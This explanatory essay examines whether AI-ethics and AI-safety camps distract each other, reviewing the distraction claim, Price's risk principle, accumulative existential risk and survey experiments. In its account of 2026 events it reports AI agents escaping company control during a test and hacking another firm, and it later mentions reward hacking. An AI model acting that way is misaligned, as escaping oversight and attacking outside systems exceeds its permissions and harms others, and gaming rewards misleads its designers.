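# Do disputes over AI safety priorities distract from shared concerns, and how does the field handle disagreement?

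## Who disagrees about AI priorities, and what do they disagree about?

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers deserve attention first. Some prioritize existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others prioritize present harms, meaning the biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes and lost work that AI systems already cause. Researchers have argued over this for about a decade, and politicians, executives and newspaper columnists have joined in since 2023.

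Two complaints about the dispute recur. The distraction claim is that attention to one class of AI risk reduces attention, money or action for another. Critics usually make this claim about talk of extinction, though in principle attention to other risks could also distract from extinction. The wasted-effort claim is that the quarrel itself uses up effort that both sides could put into problems they share. Both claims are hard to judge without knowing who the parties are and what divides them, and they disagree about several things at once.

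### The camps

Commentators usually sort the parties into camps, loose groups of people who share a view of which AI risks matter most. Many people fit more than one.

AI ethics is research and advocacy on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI systems in use. Two of its best-known figures are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview from 1 October, Gebru accused technology leaders of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, and so avoiding liability under existing laws. Gebru calls this "regulatory capture", an industry's success in shaping the rules meant to restrain it. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies,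 existing or imminent. If that is right, the question of when "AI" will escape human control is badly formed.

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing large-scale harm, and it has historically focused on loss of control and catastrophe. Its most famous advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Many of the people giving such warnings also build the technology, as the news agency AFP pointed out in a September 2026 guide, published in The Standard as *Doomers and boosters*. An obvious example is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His critics call it hypocritical to warn about AI while building it.

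The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) offer a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean that AI is minor. They also expect its big economic effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building applications on it and getting people to adopt them happen on different timescales. This camp shares the AI ethics camp's distrust of talk about superintelligence, but the two are distinct. Watters (2026) rejected the "normal technology" label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a lecture series critical of AI in education.

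Accelerationists want AI development to go faster and governments to stay out of the way. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Trump adviser David Sacks are the usual examples. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. Accelerationists also accuse the safety camp of acting as a front for companies that want regulation to crush their smaller rivals. Gebru makes a similar charge of regulatory capture, but she wants the law to constrain AI companies, while Andreessen wants less regulation.

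Populists on the left and right have also joined the debate. Senator Bernie Sanders describes AI as a tool of "oligarchs" that threatens working people, and has proposed a moratorium on new data centres and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has co-sponsored a bill to classify AI systems as products, so that people they harm could sue. In September 2026 Sanders appeared on stage with Steve Bannon, a leading figure in Donald Trump's MAGA movement, according to *Kdo přežije ve věku AI* (2026) in the Czech weekly Respekt.

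The press tends to draw a simpler picture. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* maps the people driving the fight in September 2026. It divides executives into those who want to slow down, those who want to speed up, and a middle group that wants guardrails without a halt, and it sorts politicians by whether they would regulate. The AFP guide uses similar groups: "doomers", accelerationists and cautious companies. Both are useful on who holds power, but both leave out AI ethics researchers. Bender has criticised this kind of omission, objecting to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" in remarks quoted in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The essay's own interpretation is that reporters listen to industry insiders, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and ignore outside critics or file them under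 scepticism.

### How the quarrel grew

Crawford and Calo (2016) made an early and influential statement of the complaint after a series of White House workshops on the future of AI. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, they argued that fears about AI's future impacts were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They pointed out that hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems, yet researchers had no agreed way to assess the lasting effects on the people subject to them. They asked, for example, whether software that predicts crime from historical data was driving the overpolicing of marginalised communities.

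Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016) reproduced one of their examples of what they thought a narrow technical view would miss. A machine-learning system predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the records the system learned from rarely showed them as needing further care. Finding the error required understanding both how the hospital worked and how the algorithm worked.

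The AI ethics and AI safety communities had different origins and came to distrust each other over time. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety has older roots in control theory, but its present community formed largely around the aim of reducing existential risk. The two communities often had little real contact, and they built up grievances. Ethics researchers described the safety camp as a cloistered, elitist group with a corrupt ideology. Safety researchers complained that they were getting insults instead of arguments, and that fixing algorithmic bias while ignoring uncontrollable AI was like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues want to debunk these views as stereotypes, but people acted on them.

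The argument became public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Critics replied that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and too little on the harm the industry was already causing.

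That criticism is only partly fair to the text. Its questions cover propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs as well as nonhuman minds and the loss of control of civilisation. Its demands include liability for harm caused by AI, independent audits, and watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material. Its first footnoted reference is a paper by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. But its one urgent demand, a six-month pause in training, applied only to future models more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have done nothing about the systems that hospitals, employers and police forces were already using.

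Two months later, on 30 May, a second organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that the leaders of the biggest companies had been "notably absent" from the pause letter. The difference is easy to explain, since the statement committed its signatories to nothing in particular, while the letter would have stopped their work. To people who already suspected that talk of extinction suited the industry, the list of names looked like confirmation. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the press release,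 but they were not in the sentence people signed. An editorial in the journal Nature took up the critics' case that June.

The arguments intensified again in the late summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace should slow, but President Trump refused.

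The old dispute soon reappeared, this time within the political left. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), argued that AI is already wreaking havoc, so nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* told a similar readership to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Elsewhere, Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complained that only two opinions were getting through: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing. It rejected the marketing theory because a pause would hurt the companies' revenue and their plans to sell shares to the public.

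### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Bristow and colleagues object to calling the two research camps "near-term" and "long-term", as writers often do. Bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" is inaccurate, and it can imply that the people working on them are short-sighted. "Long-term" makes the other camp sound far-sighted, and it is probably inaccurate too, because failures to control AI could do serious harm within a decade.

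The labels have since become less apt, because someone who fears extinction may now have an earlier date in mind than someone who expects AI to reshape work slowly. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, while Narayanan, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, expects AI's effects to arrive over "decades, not months or years".

"Ethics" and "safety" are imperfect names too, though neither implies anything about timing. How much to care about future people is an ethical question, and biased police software is a safety matter for anyone it helps to jail. The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. It once covered practical problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, according to *Doomsday to Utopia*, ITPro Today's 2023 guide to the factions.

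No pair of labels fits everyone. Sanders wants both to ban superintelligence and to tax AI companies for the public's benefit. Elon Musk signed the pause letter, then founded an AI company, and in September 2026 said Amodei was right about slowing down. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but still found the account "disconcerting (and plausible)", according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry and is glad people research them.

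### Four kinds of disagreement

Some of the dispute is factual, about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come. Bristow and colleagues call this arguably one of the root differences between the two research camps, along with differences in values and culture. Safety researchers generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers see almost no chance of this in the foreseeable future. The answer affects how urgent the problem is, what regulation would be proportionate, and whether people who talk about rogue AI seem to be arguing in good faith.

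Evidence ought to help here, because people can test the smaller predictions behind a figure like Hubinger's, such as how quickly AI systems will improve or whether companies will keep them under control. They can't test the figure itself, because there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, and Big Technology dismisses such percentages as guesswork for that reason. Tests of the smaller predictions do sometimes change people's views. After the incidents of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still maintained that dangerous behaviour had come to light well before it could do serious damage, as their view implies.

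Other disagreements are over values. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has argued that low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and others are already at risk from AI systems. In remarks quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that waiting for a threat that also endangers the most privileged implies that present threats "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world". Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, because it seeks the greatest benefit for the greatest number of people, including future generations. They say the ethics agenda gives priority to those who are worst off or whom society treats unequally.

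Both sides could agree on the size of the risk from AI and still disagree about priorities, and no experiment could settle that disagreement. If they agreed that AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would be 80 million of the roughly eight billion people alive, before counting anyone not yet born. A utilitarian may conclude that little else matters as much. Someone else may accept the arithmetic and still hold that a society owes more to the people it is wronging today than to a statistical expectation, or that people who do not yet exist have a weaker claim.

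People who share forecasts and values can still disagree about strategy. Amodei and Yudkowsky both fear that AI could end in catastrophe. Amodei responded by founding a company that builds advanced AI and by lobbying for regulation, while Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that stopping the danger might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre. People in the AI safety camp have also long disagreed about whether to work at AI companies at all. Outside that camp, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. Evidence can show whether a policy had the effect its backers promised, but how much risk to run in the meantime, and who should bear it, is again a question of values.

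Lastly, the camps disagree over how to divide money and attention. Ethics researchers object that existential risk draws funding, students and officials' time away from pressing social harms. Some in the safety camp deny that they have the larger share, and the two sides also dispute how far one's gain is the other's loss. Researchers can measure much of this by counting grants, papers, news stories and laws, and by checking whether one topic shrinks when the other grows. Even complete data would not show what the right split is, because that depends on how likely an existential catastrophe is and how much weight to give different people's harms.

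## What does it mean to say that one AI risk distracts from another?

People usually make the distraction claim in a sentence or two. After Coxon and Hubinger's warnings in September 2026, an L.A. Times columnist wrote in *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that such warnings "distract from the real, present-day harms produced by the AI industry", citing job losses and environmental damage from data centres. Gebru made a similar point in a CNN interview late that year. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she said the conversation often shifts to future autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry, leaving algorithmic discrimination and the concentration of power in the background.

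Neither remark explains how a warning about one danger takes anything away from another. As an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. Attention, money and political time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them.
3. Present harms get less as a result.
4. AI companies gain, because governments put off making rules for products already on sale.

Critics conclude that people should talk less about extinction, though they don't strictly need all four premises to get there. Talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms such as bias or fraud without helping any company profit, or the reverse. But critics often make both charges, and the one against the companies is much of what makes the argument persuasive.

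### The critics' case

The best-known statement of the distraction claim is the Nature editorial of June 2023, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", whereas serious discussion of actual risks is. The editors also compared warnings about existential risk to "a magician's sleight of hand".

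*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' reasons. Talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race each other to build them. That race attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes a war with AI weapons more likely. Such talk also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about risks and rules, and shuts other people out.

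Bender made the case at greater length that August with Alex Hanna, the director of research at the institute Gebru founded. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists harms that AI systems already cause, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They also describe how talk of extinction might influence policy. In their account, company labs publish impressive reports about their systems, which outsiders can't check because the companies keep the training data secret. People who fear rogue machines cite the reports, and officials turn their attention to imaginary scenarios. Their example is the summer of 2023, when executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call "toothless".

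The essay's claim that language models can't reason is out of date because AI has since improved. The distraction claim doesn't depend on it, since warnings about powerful systems could draw attention away from wage theft as easily as hype about weak systems could. But Hanna and Bender also think the danger of extinction is imaginary, and anyone who agrees will consider all attention to it wasted, even if present harms get no less attention as a result.

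In another version of the argument, extinction is a real but remote possibility. As Roytburg and Miller (2025) present it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, putting unlikely but enormous risks first leads to "deferred justice": people whom AI systems wrong today have to wait until someone has dealt with a disaster that may never come.

### Why the size of the total matters

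Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society devotes 100 units of effort to the risks of AI, 20 to catastrophe and 80 to present harms. Then a run of frightening news doubles catastrophe's share to 40 per cent. If the total stays at 100, present harms get 60, a quarter less than before. But the alarm may also bring in new money and people. If it raises the total to 150, catastrophe gets 60 and present harms get 90, which is a smaller share but more effort than before. Present harms get their original 80 units if the total reaches about 133.

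Present harms receive fewer resources only if the total is fixed or grows too slowly to make up for their smaller share. Limited resources don't guarantee this, because a limited total can still grow.

Some of the resources that AI risks compete for are close to fixed. A newspaper has one lead story a day, and a minister who spends an hour on rogue AI can't spend that hour on faulty police software. The supply of money and researchers can grow more easily, at least over a few years, because both can come from outside AI. Concern may not need to be divided at all, since people could become more afraid of extinction without worrying less about fraud. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this possibility in survey experiments.

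Laws don't divide neatly either. Swoboda and colleagues point out that regulating current harms may also reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. They do concede that there are some trade-offs. A regulator worried about bias might want companies to clean prejudiced material out of their training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless. (One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

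A rise from 80 units to 90 wouldn't prove that talk of extinction was harmless, though. ChatGPT made people more interested in AI risks of every kind, and the total might have reached 150 without anyone mentioning extinction. If catastrophe had kept its original 20 per cent, present harms would have received 120. On that comparison, talk of extinction left present harms with 30 fewer units, even though they ended up with more than before. Critics could just as easily make the opposite mistake, blaming people who warn about extinction when funding for work on present harms fell because of a recession or a hostile government.

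### Do companies gain?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies defend themselves by shifting attention from current harms to future ones. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he compares them with the cigarette makers whose executives met in New York in December 1953, though the cigarette makers answered the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In his view, the shift makes current harms look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to control what they have built.

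Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in Brussels. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. These events fit his theory, but companies were also lobbying against the act in the ordinary way, and successful lobbying would have produced the same sequence.

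The tobacco comparison also weakens his argument, as he partly admits. He notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues say the same of tobacco and energy companies, and think that exaggerating the danger would be risky for an AI company because frightened voters and officials are likely to demand more regulation of current products. They also question whether fear brought in the investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation for the rise is that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time.

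In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) believes that AI companies have profited from warnings about extinction without plotting to do so. He takes the posts by Coxon and Hubinger as good evidence that people at the leading companies really do fear extinction. But he thinks venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone raises the alarm, so a decade of warnings has made those companies richer and more powerful. If he is right, the warnings have worsened the concentration of power, which is itself a danger people worry about. Checking this would require knowing how much investors would have put in without the warnings, and they had plenty of other reasons to invest.

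### "Big bang, low bar"

In his reply to Nature, Price argues that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He calls this rule "big bang, low bar". Emergency doctors already follow it. They test many patients whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Price concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction from AI, and he says Nature's editors can't have had the expertise to meet it.

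Price uses aviation to get a rough figure. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day, so about three serious accidents a year would be roughly one for every 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk anyone should accept from AI that could wipe out the species. The Space Shuttle had a much lower safety standard. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, and its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who had warned that the cold would damage seals in the Challenger's rockets, and all seven crew members died.

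The comparison is also crude because a flight is an obvious unit for counting accidents, and AI has no equivalent. A limit of one in 10 million could apply to each new model, to each year or to the whole development of AI, and these would be very different standards.

Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since someone could block any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the usual story, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

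Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry, but replies that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm, and here that includes some of the field's leading scientists. Price also replies that the objection is about tiny probabilities, while people give much higher ones for an AI disaster. Hubinger's 10 per cent, for example, is a million times Price's limit.

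That second answer depends on how seriously one takes figures like Hubinger's. In the L.A. Times, Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, calls such predictions "prophecies". Price thinks that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to decide anyway. His argument doesn't require Hubinger to be right, because under his rule a critic could ignore the risk only if they were confident that the true figure was below about one in 10 million. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues thought that extinction threats could probably be dismissed, but even they acknowledged that such threats "cannot be ruled out".

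But the principle doesn't settle how much to spend. A 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 800 million, while a one in 10 million chance has an expected toll of 800. A toll of 800 might justify funding a few research groups, and 800 million might justify reorganising governments, yet the principle leads to the same advice in both cases, which is to take the risk seriously.

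How much to spend on a problem also depends on whether real progress is possible with the effort and resources available, and on how many people are already working on it. One more inspector might do more good checking hiring software for bias than joining a large team that has no idea how to control a superintelligence, even if superintelligence is the greater danger. Price says that his principle has implications for how to allocate time and money, but he recommends only a "joined-up approach" that covers both kinds of risk. This is a good answer to anyone who wants all talk of extinction to stop, but it doesn't address critics who think extinction deserves some attention but less than it already gets.

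### The same charge in reverse

Work on present harms could also distract from preventing catastrophe. If present harms take up 90 of a fixed 100 units of effort instead of 80, the effort left for catastrophe falls by half, from 20 units to 10. Some in the safety camp think something like this has happened. Yudkowsky has complained that lesser modern problems displaced the work of stopping AI from killing everyone.

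Part of this complaint is about remedies. Removing racial bias from a system improves a company's product but doesn't weaken its reasons to build a more powerful one. People who want to halt development say that a halt would also prevent many of the social harms that more powerful systems would cause, whereas fixing bias does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. That is true of future systems, but a halt would not remove the biased software that courts and employers already use.

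Researchers would have to test this reverse claim separately, because talk of bias could reduce concern about extinction even if talk of extinction doesn't reduce concern about bias.

Engineers make a different complaint about AI ethics, that its demands are too vague to carry out. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Scoping Argument". An engineer can't directly turn a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" into a change in how a model is built or trained. AI safety has a more convenient list of technical problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

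This is a fair criticism of some writing on AI ethics, but not of the whole field. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru measured how much worse commercial gender-classification systems performed on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, which gave the makers something definite to fix. Many of the field's other demands are for legislators and courts, and a liability law doesn't have to specify how to train a model. A precise target also doesn't guarantee that the work is useful. Roytburg and Miller mention critics who say that safety researchers use test scores as stand-ins for the values they care about, which these critics call "safetywashing".

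### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

Both camps' charges assume that the work can be divided into two categories. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the usual division is unsound, because harms that look merely social could together cause an existential catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh calls the familiar kind of existential risk "decisive" because a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe abruptly. In the standard example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips seizes computers, factories and raw materials to make more of them, and kills people because they might switch it off.

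"Accumulative" existential risk comes from smaller disruptions rather than from such a takeover. These disruptions build up over time and weaken society's ability to recover from shocks, until another event causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gases are comparable, since each emission does little by itself.

Kasirzadeh describes a scenario set in 2040 to show how this might happen. Each failure makes the next one worse, though no single AI system aims to destroy anything. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart fridges and mirrors, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, and the blackouts crash financial markets that were already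 unstable. People who have stopped trusting official information riot, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any of them, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the world recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real, and says people should therefore monitor it for early warning signs and test the hypothesis with computer simulations.

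If the hypothesis is even partly right, the 20 units for catastrophe and the 80 for present harms overlap. Protecting power grids from cyberattacks would count towards both, and so might protecting people's trust in what they read. Hinton has said his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he doesn't consider "existentially serious". In Kasirzadeh's view, no one can tell whether a harm is existentially serious by looking at it in isolation.

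Kasirzadeh says that some social risks have no existential implications, and a wrongful arrest is an injustice whether or not it contributes to the collapse of civilisation. Governments also still have to choose priorities, because the two kinds of risk call for different responses. Decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risk calls for many separate bodies that monitor their own sectors and share what they find. A government could fund one approach and neglect the other.

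### The wasted-effort claim

The wasted-effort claim assumes that the camps share some goals, that they would work on those goals if they weren't arguing, and that the argument achieves too little to justify the effort. It doesn't depend on who is right about extinction. Price makes the claim briefly when he calls the polarisation "a wholly unnecessary distraction" from some of the most important issues of the time.

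In *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, a writer from the safety camp goes further, arguing that the industry gains from the quarrel because both camps want regulation and companies can block it while the two fight each other. The companies had the resources to do so. Two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, and Meta had thirty lobbyists working on AI.

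The writer also suspects companies of encouraging the dispute. The writer's example is Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that people should worry about "current problems", such as detecting AI-generated content, instead of "speculative future risks". Nature's editors had said much the same, but the writer doubts that Meta cares about present harms. Clegg's remark is hard to reconcile with the theory that the industry promotes fear of extinction to escape regulation, unless different companies benefit from different fears. It is also weak evidence of a plan to divide Meta's critics, because a company that finds extinction warnings inconvenient already has a reason to play them down.

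The lobbying figures show that companies are powerful, but not that the quarrel helped them. By the writer's own account, both camps supported the EU AI Act and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so they could back the same rules despite disliking each other.

The two camps could lose time or influence by quarreling. If each has 50 units of effort and uses five to attack the other, a truce would free at most ten of the 100. The loss of influence could be much greater if a senator hears two groups of experts call each other frauds and decides to do nothing.

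How much of the time spent on this dispute is wasted depends partly on whether the distraction claim is true. If talk of extinction does take effort away from work on present harms, ethics researchers have good reason to spend time opposing it, because they are defending their own work. Otherwise, the two camps are arguing about a loss that hasn't happened.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test whether talk of extinction changes what people worry about by showing news about extinction to a random half of a group, then asking everyone how much they worry about bias or lost jobs. Such experiments can't measure effects on budgets and laws. For those, researchers need several years of records and a comparison, such as funders or countries where extinction got less attention. The distraction claim gains support if present harms received less funding or legislative attention than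 they otherwise would have, and loses support if they received as much or more, even if their share of the total fell. Individual decisions can also provide evidence, such as a foundation moving a grant from bias to rogue AI, or a committee dropping a bill on hiring software to make time for one on superintelligence.

The charge against the companies needs its own evidence. Internal messages in which executives planned to warn of extinction to delay a rule would be strong evidence of intent. A law that placed no duties on companies until AI reached some future level of ability might be evidence of the effect. Swoboda and colleagues consider such laws possible in theory, but say political leaders have not taken this approach so far. The charge would be hard to maintain if extinction warnings led to binding rules on current products sooner than companies would otherwise have faced them.

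Researchers could start testing the wasted-effort claim by measuring how much of their time the camps spend arguing with each other. The claim would gain support if a proposal both camps wanted failed because they wouldn't work together, or if lawmakers gave the experts' quarrel as their reason for doing nothing. Joint successes would count against it, as would cases where one camp's criticism led the other to correct a mistake.

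## Has talk of extinction reduced attention or money for present harms?

Talk of extinction could crowd out present harms in public opinion, news coverage, funders' budgets or legislation. The evidence is best on public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which people saw headlines about AI and then rated its dangers. Weaker evidence on news coverage, budgets and legislation comes from search data, grant records and laws.

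### What extinction headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read five headlines with short introductions. One set of headlines was about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate risks, and a third about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not in style.

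Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record in advance so they couldn't pick convenient ones afterwards.

The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1, and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim holds for public opinion, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate risks, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. This is what happened to those ratings:

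| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can cause (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if it happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will fall below 0.05 by chance, so the p-values in the table include an upward correction.

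Most of the changes are small rises, and all but one of those could easily be chance. But in Study 2, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, with a corrected p-value just above the usual threshold for significance. A critic could reasonably call this distraction. Someone who has just read about human extinction may think a biased hiring tool is as likely as before but matters less by comparison.

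Study 3 did not replicate the result. It deserves more weight than Study 2 because it had more participants, and because each of them rated every statement about immediate risks instead of one chosen at random. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale. It doesn't fully rule out Study 2's result, though, because half of the people in Study 2 were British and Study 3 had only Americans. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be a very mild distraction.

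So the paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes was more careful in the university's press release, published in SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). She said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Reading five headlines is also a brief exposure. The control group had already lived through the 2023 extinction statement and the coverage that followed, so the experiments measure the effect of a little more talk of extinction rather than the effect of all of it. Longer exposure can change beliefs about extinction. At a Harvard book event with a talk and a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public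 Event* (2026). However, an audience that starts at 50 per cent isn't typical, and people can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of fraud.

The bigger limitation is that participants can give every danger a ten, while editors and foundations have to choose which ones to cover or fund. The experiments suggest that individuals don't have a fixed total of concern to divide up, but institutions may still have a fixed total of attention or money.

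Polls taken after Coxon's warning in September 2026 fit the experiments. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey that ended on 4 October, half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. The share very concerned about people being unable to find jobs had risen from 44 per cent in July to 48 per cent. Fear of extinction clearly hadn't replaced fear of unemployment. However, Americans had also become gloomier about the economy in general, and they might have worried even more about jobs without Coxon's warning.

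People already feared AI mostly for its effects on present-day society. AI made the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, conducted that spring. "Harming the political process" came third and "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). In Britain, King's College London found that 57 per cent of the public expect AI to cause widespread unemployment, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*.

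### Concern and salience

The fears people report to pollsters are a poor guide to what they act on. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in October 2026 that concern about AI is high but its salience is very low. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked, and salience is how highly they rank the issue against others. They point out that in Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

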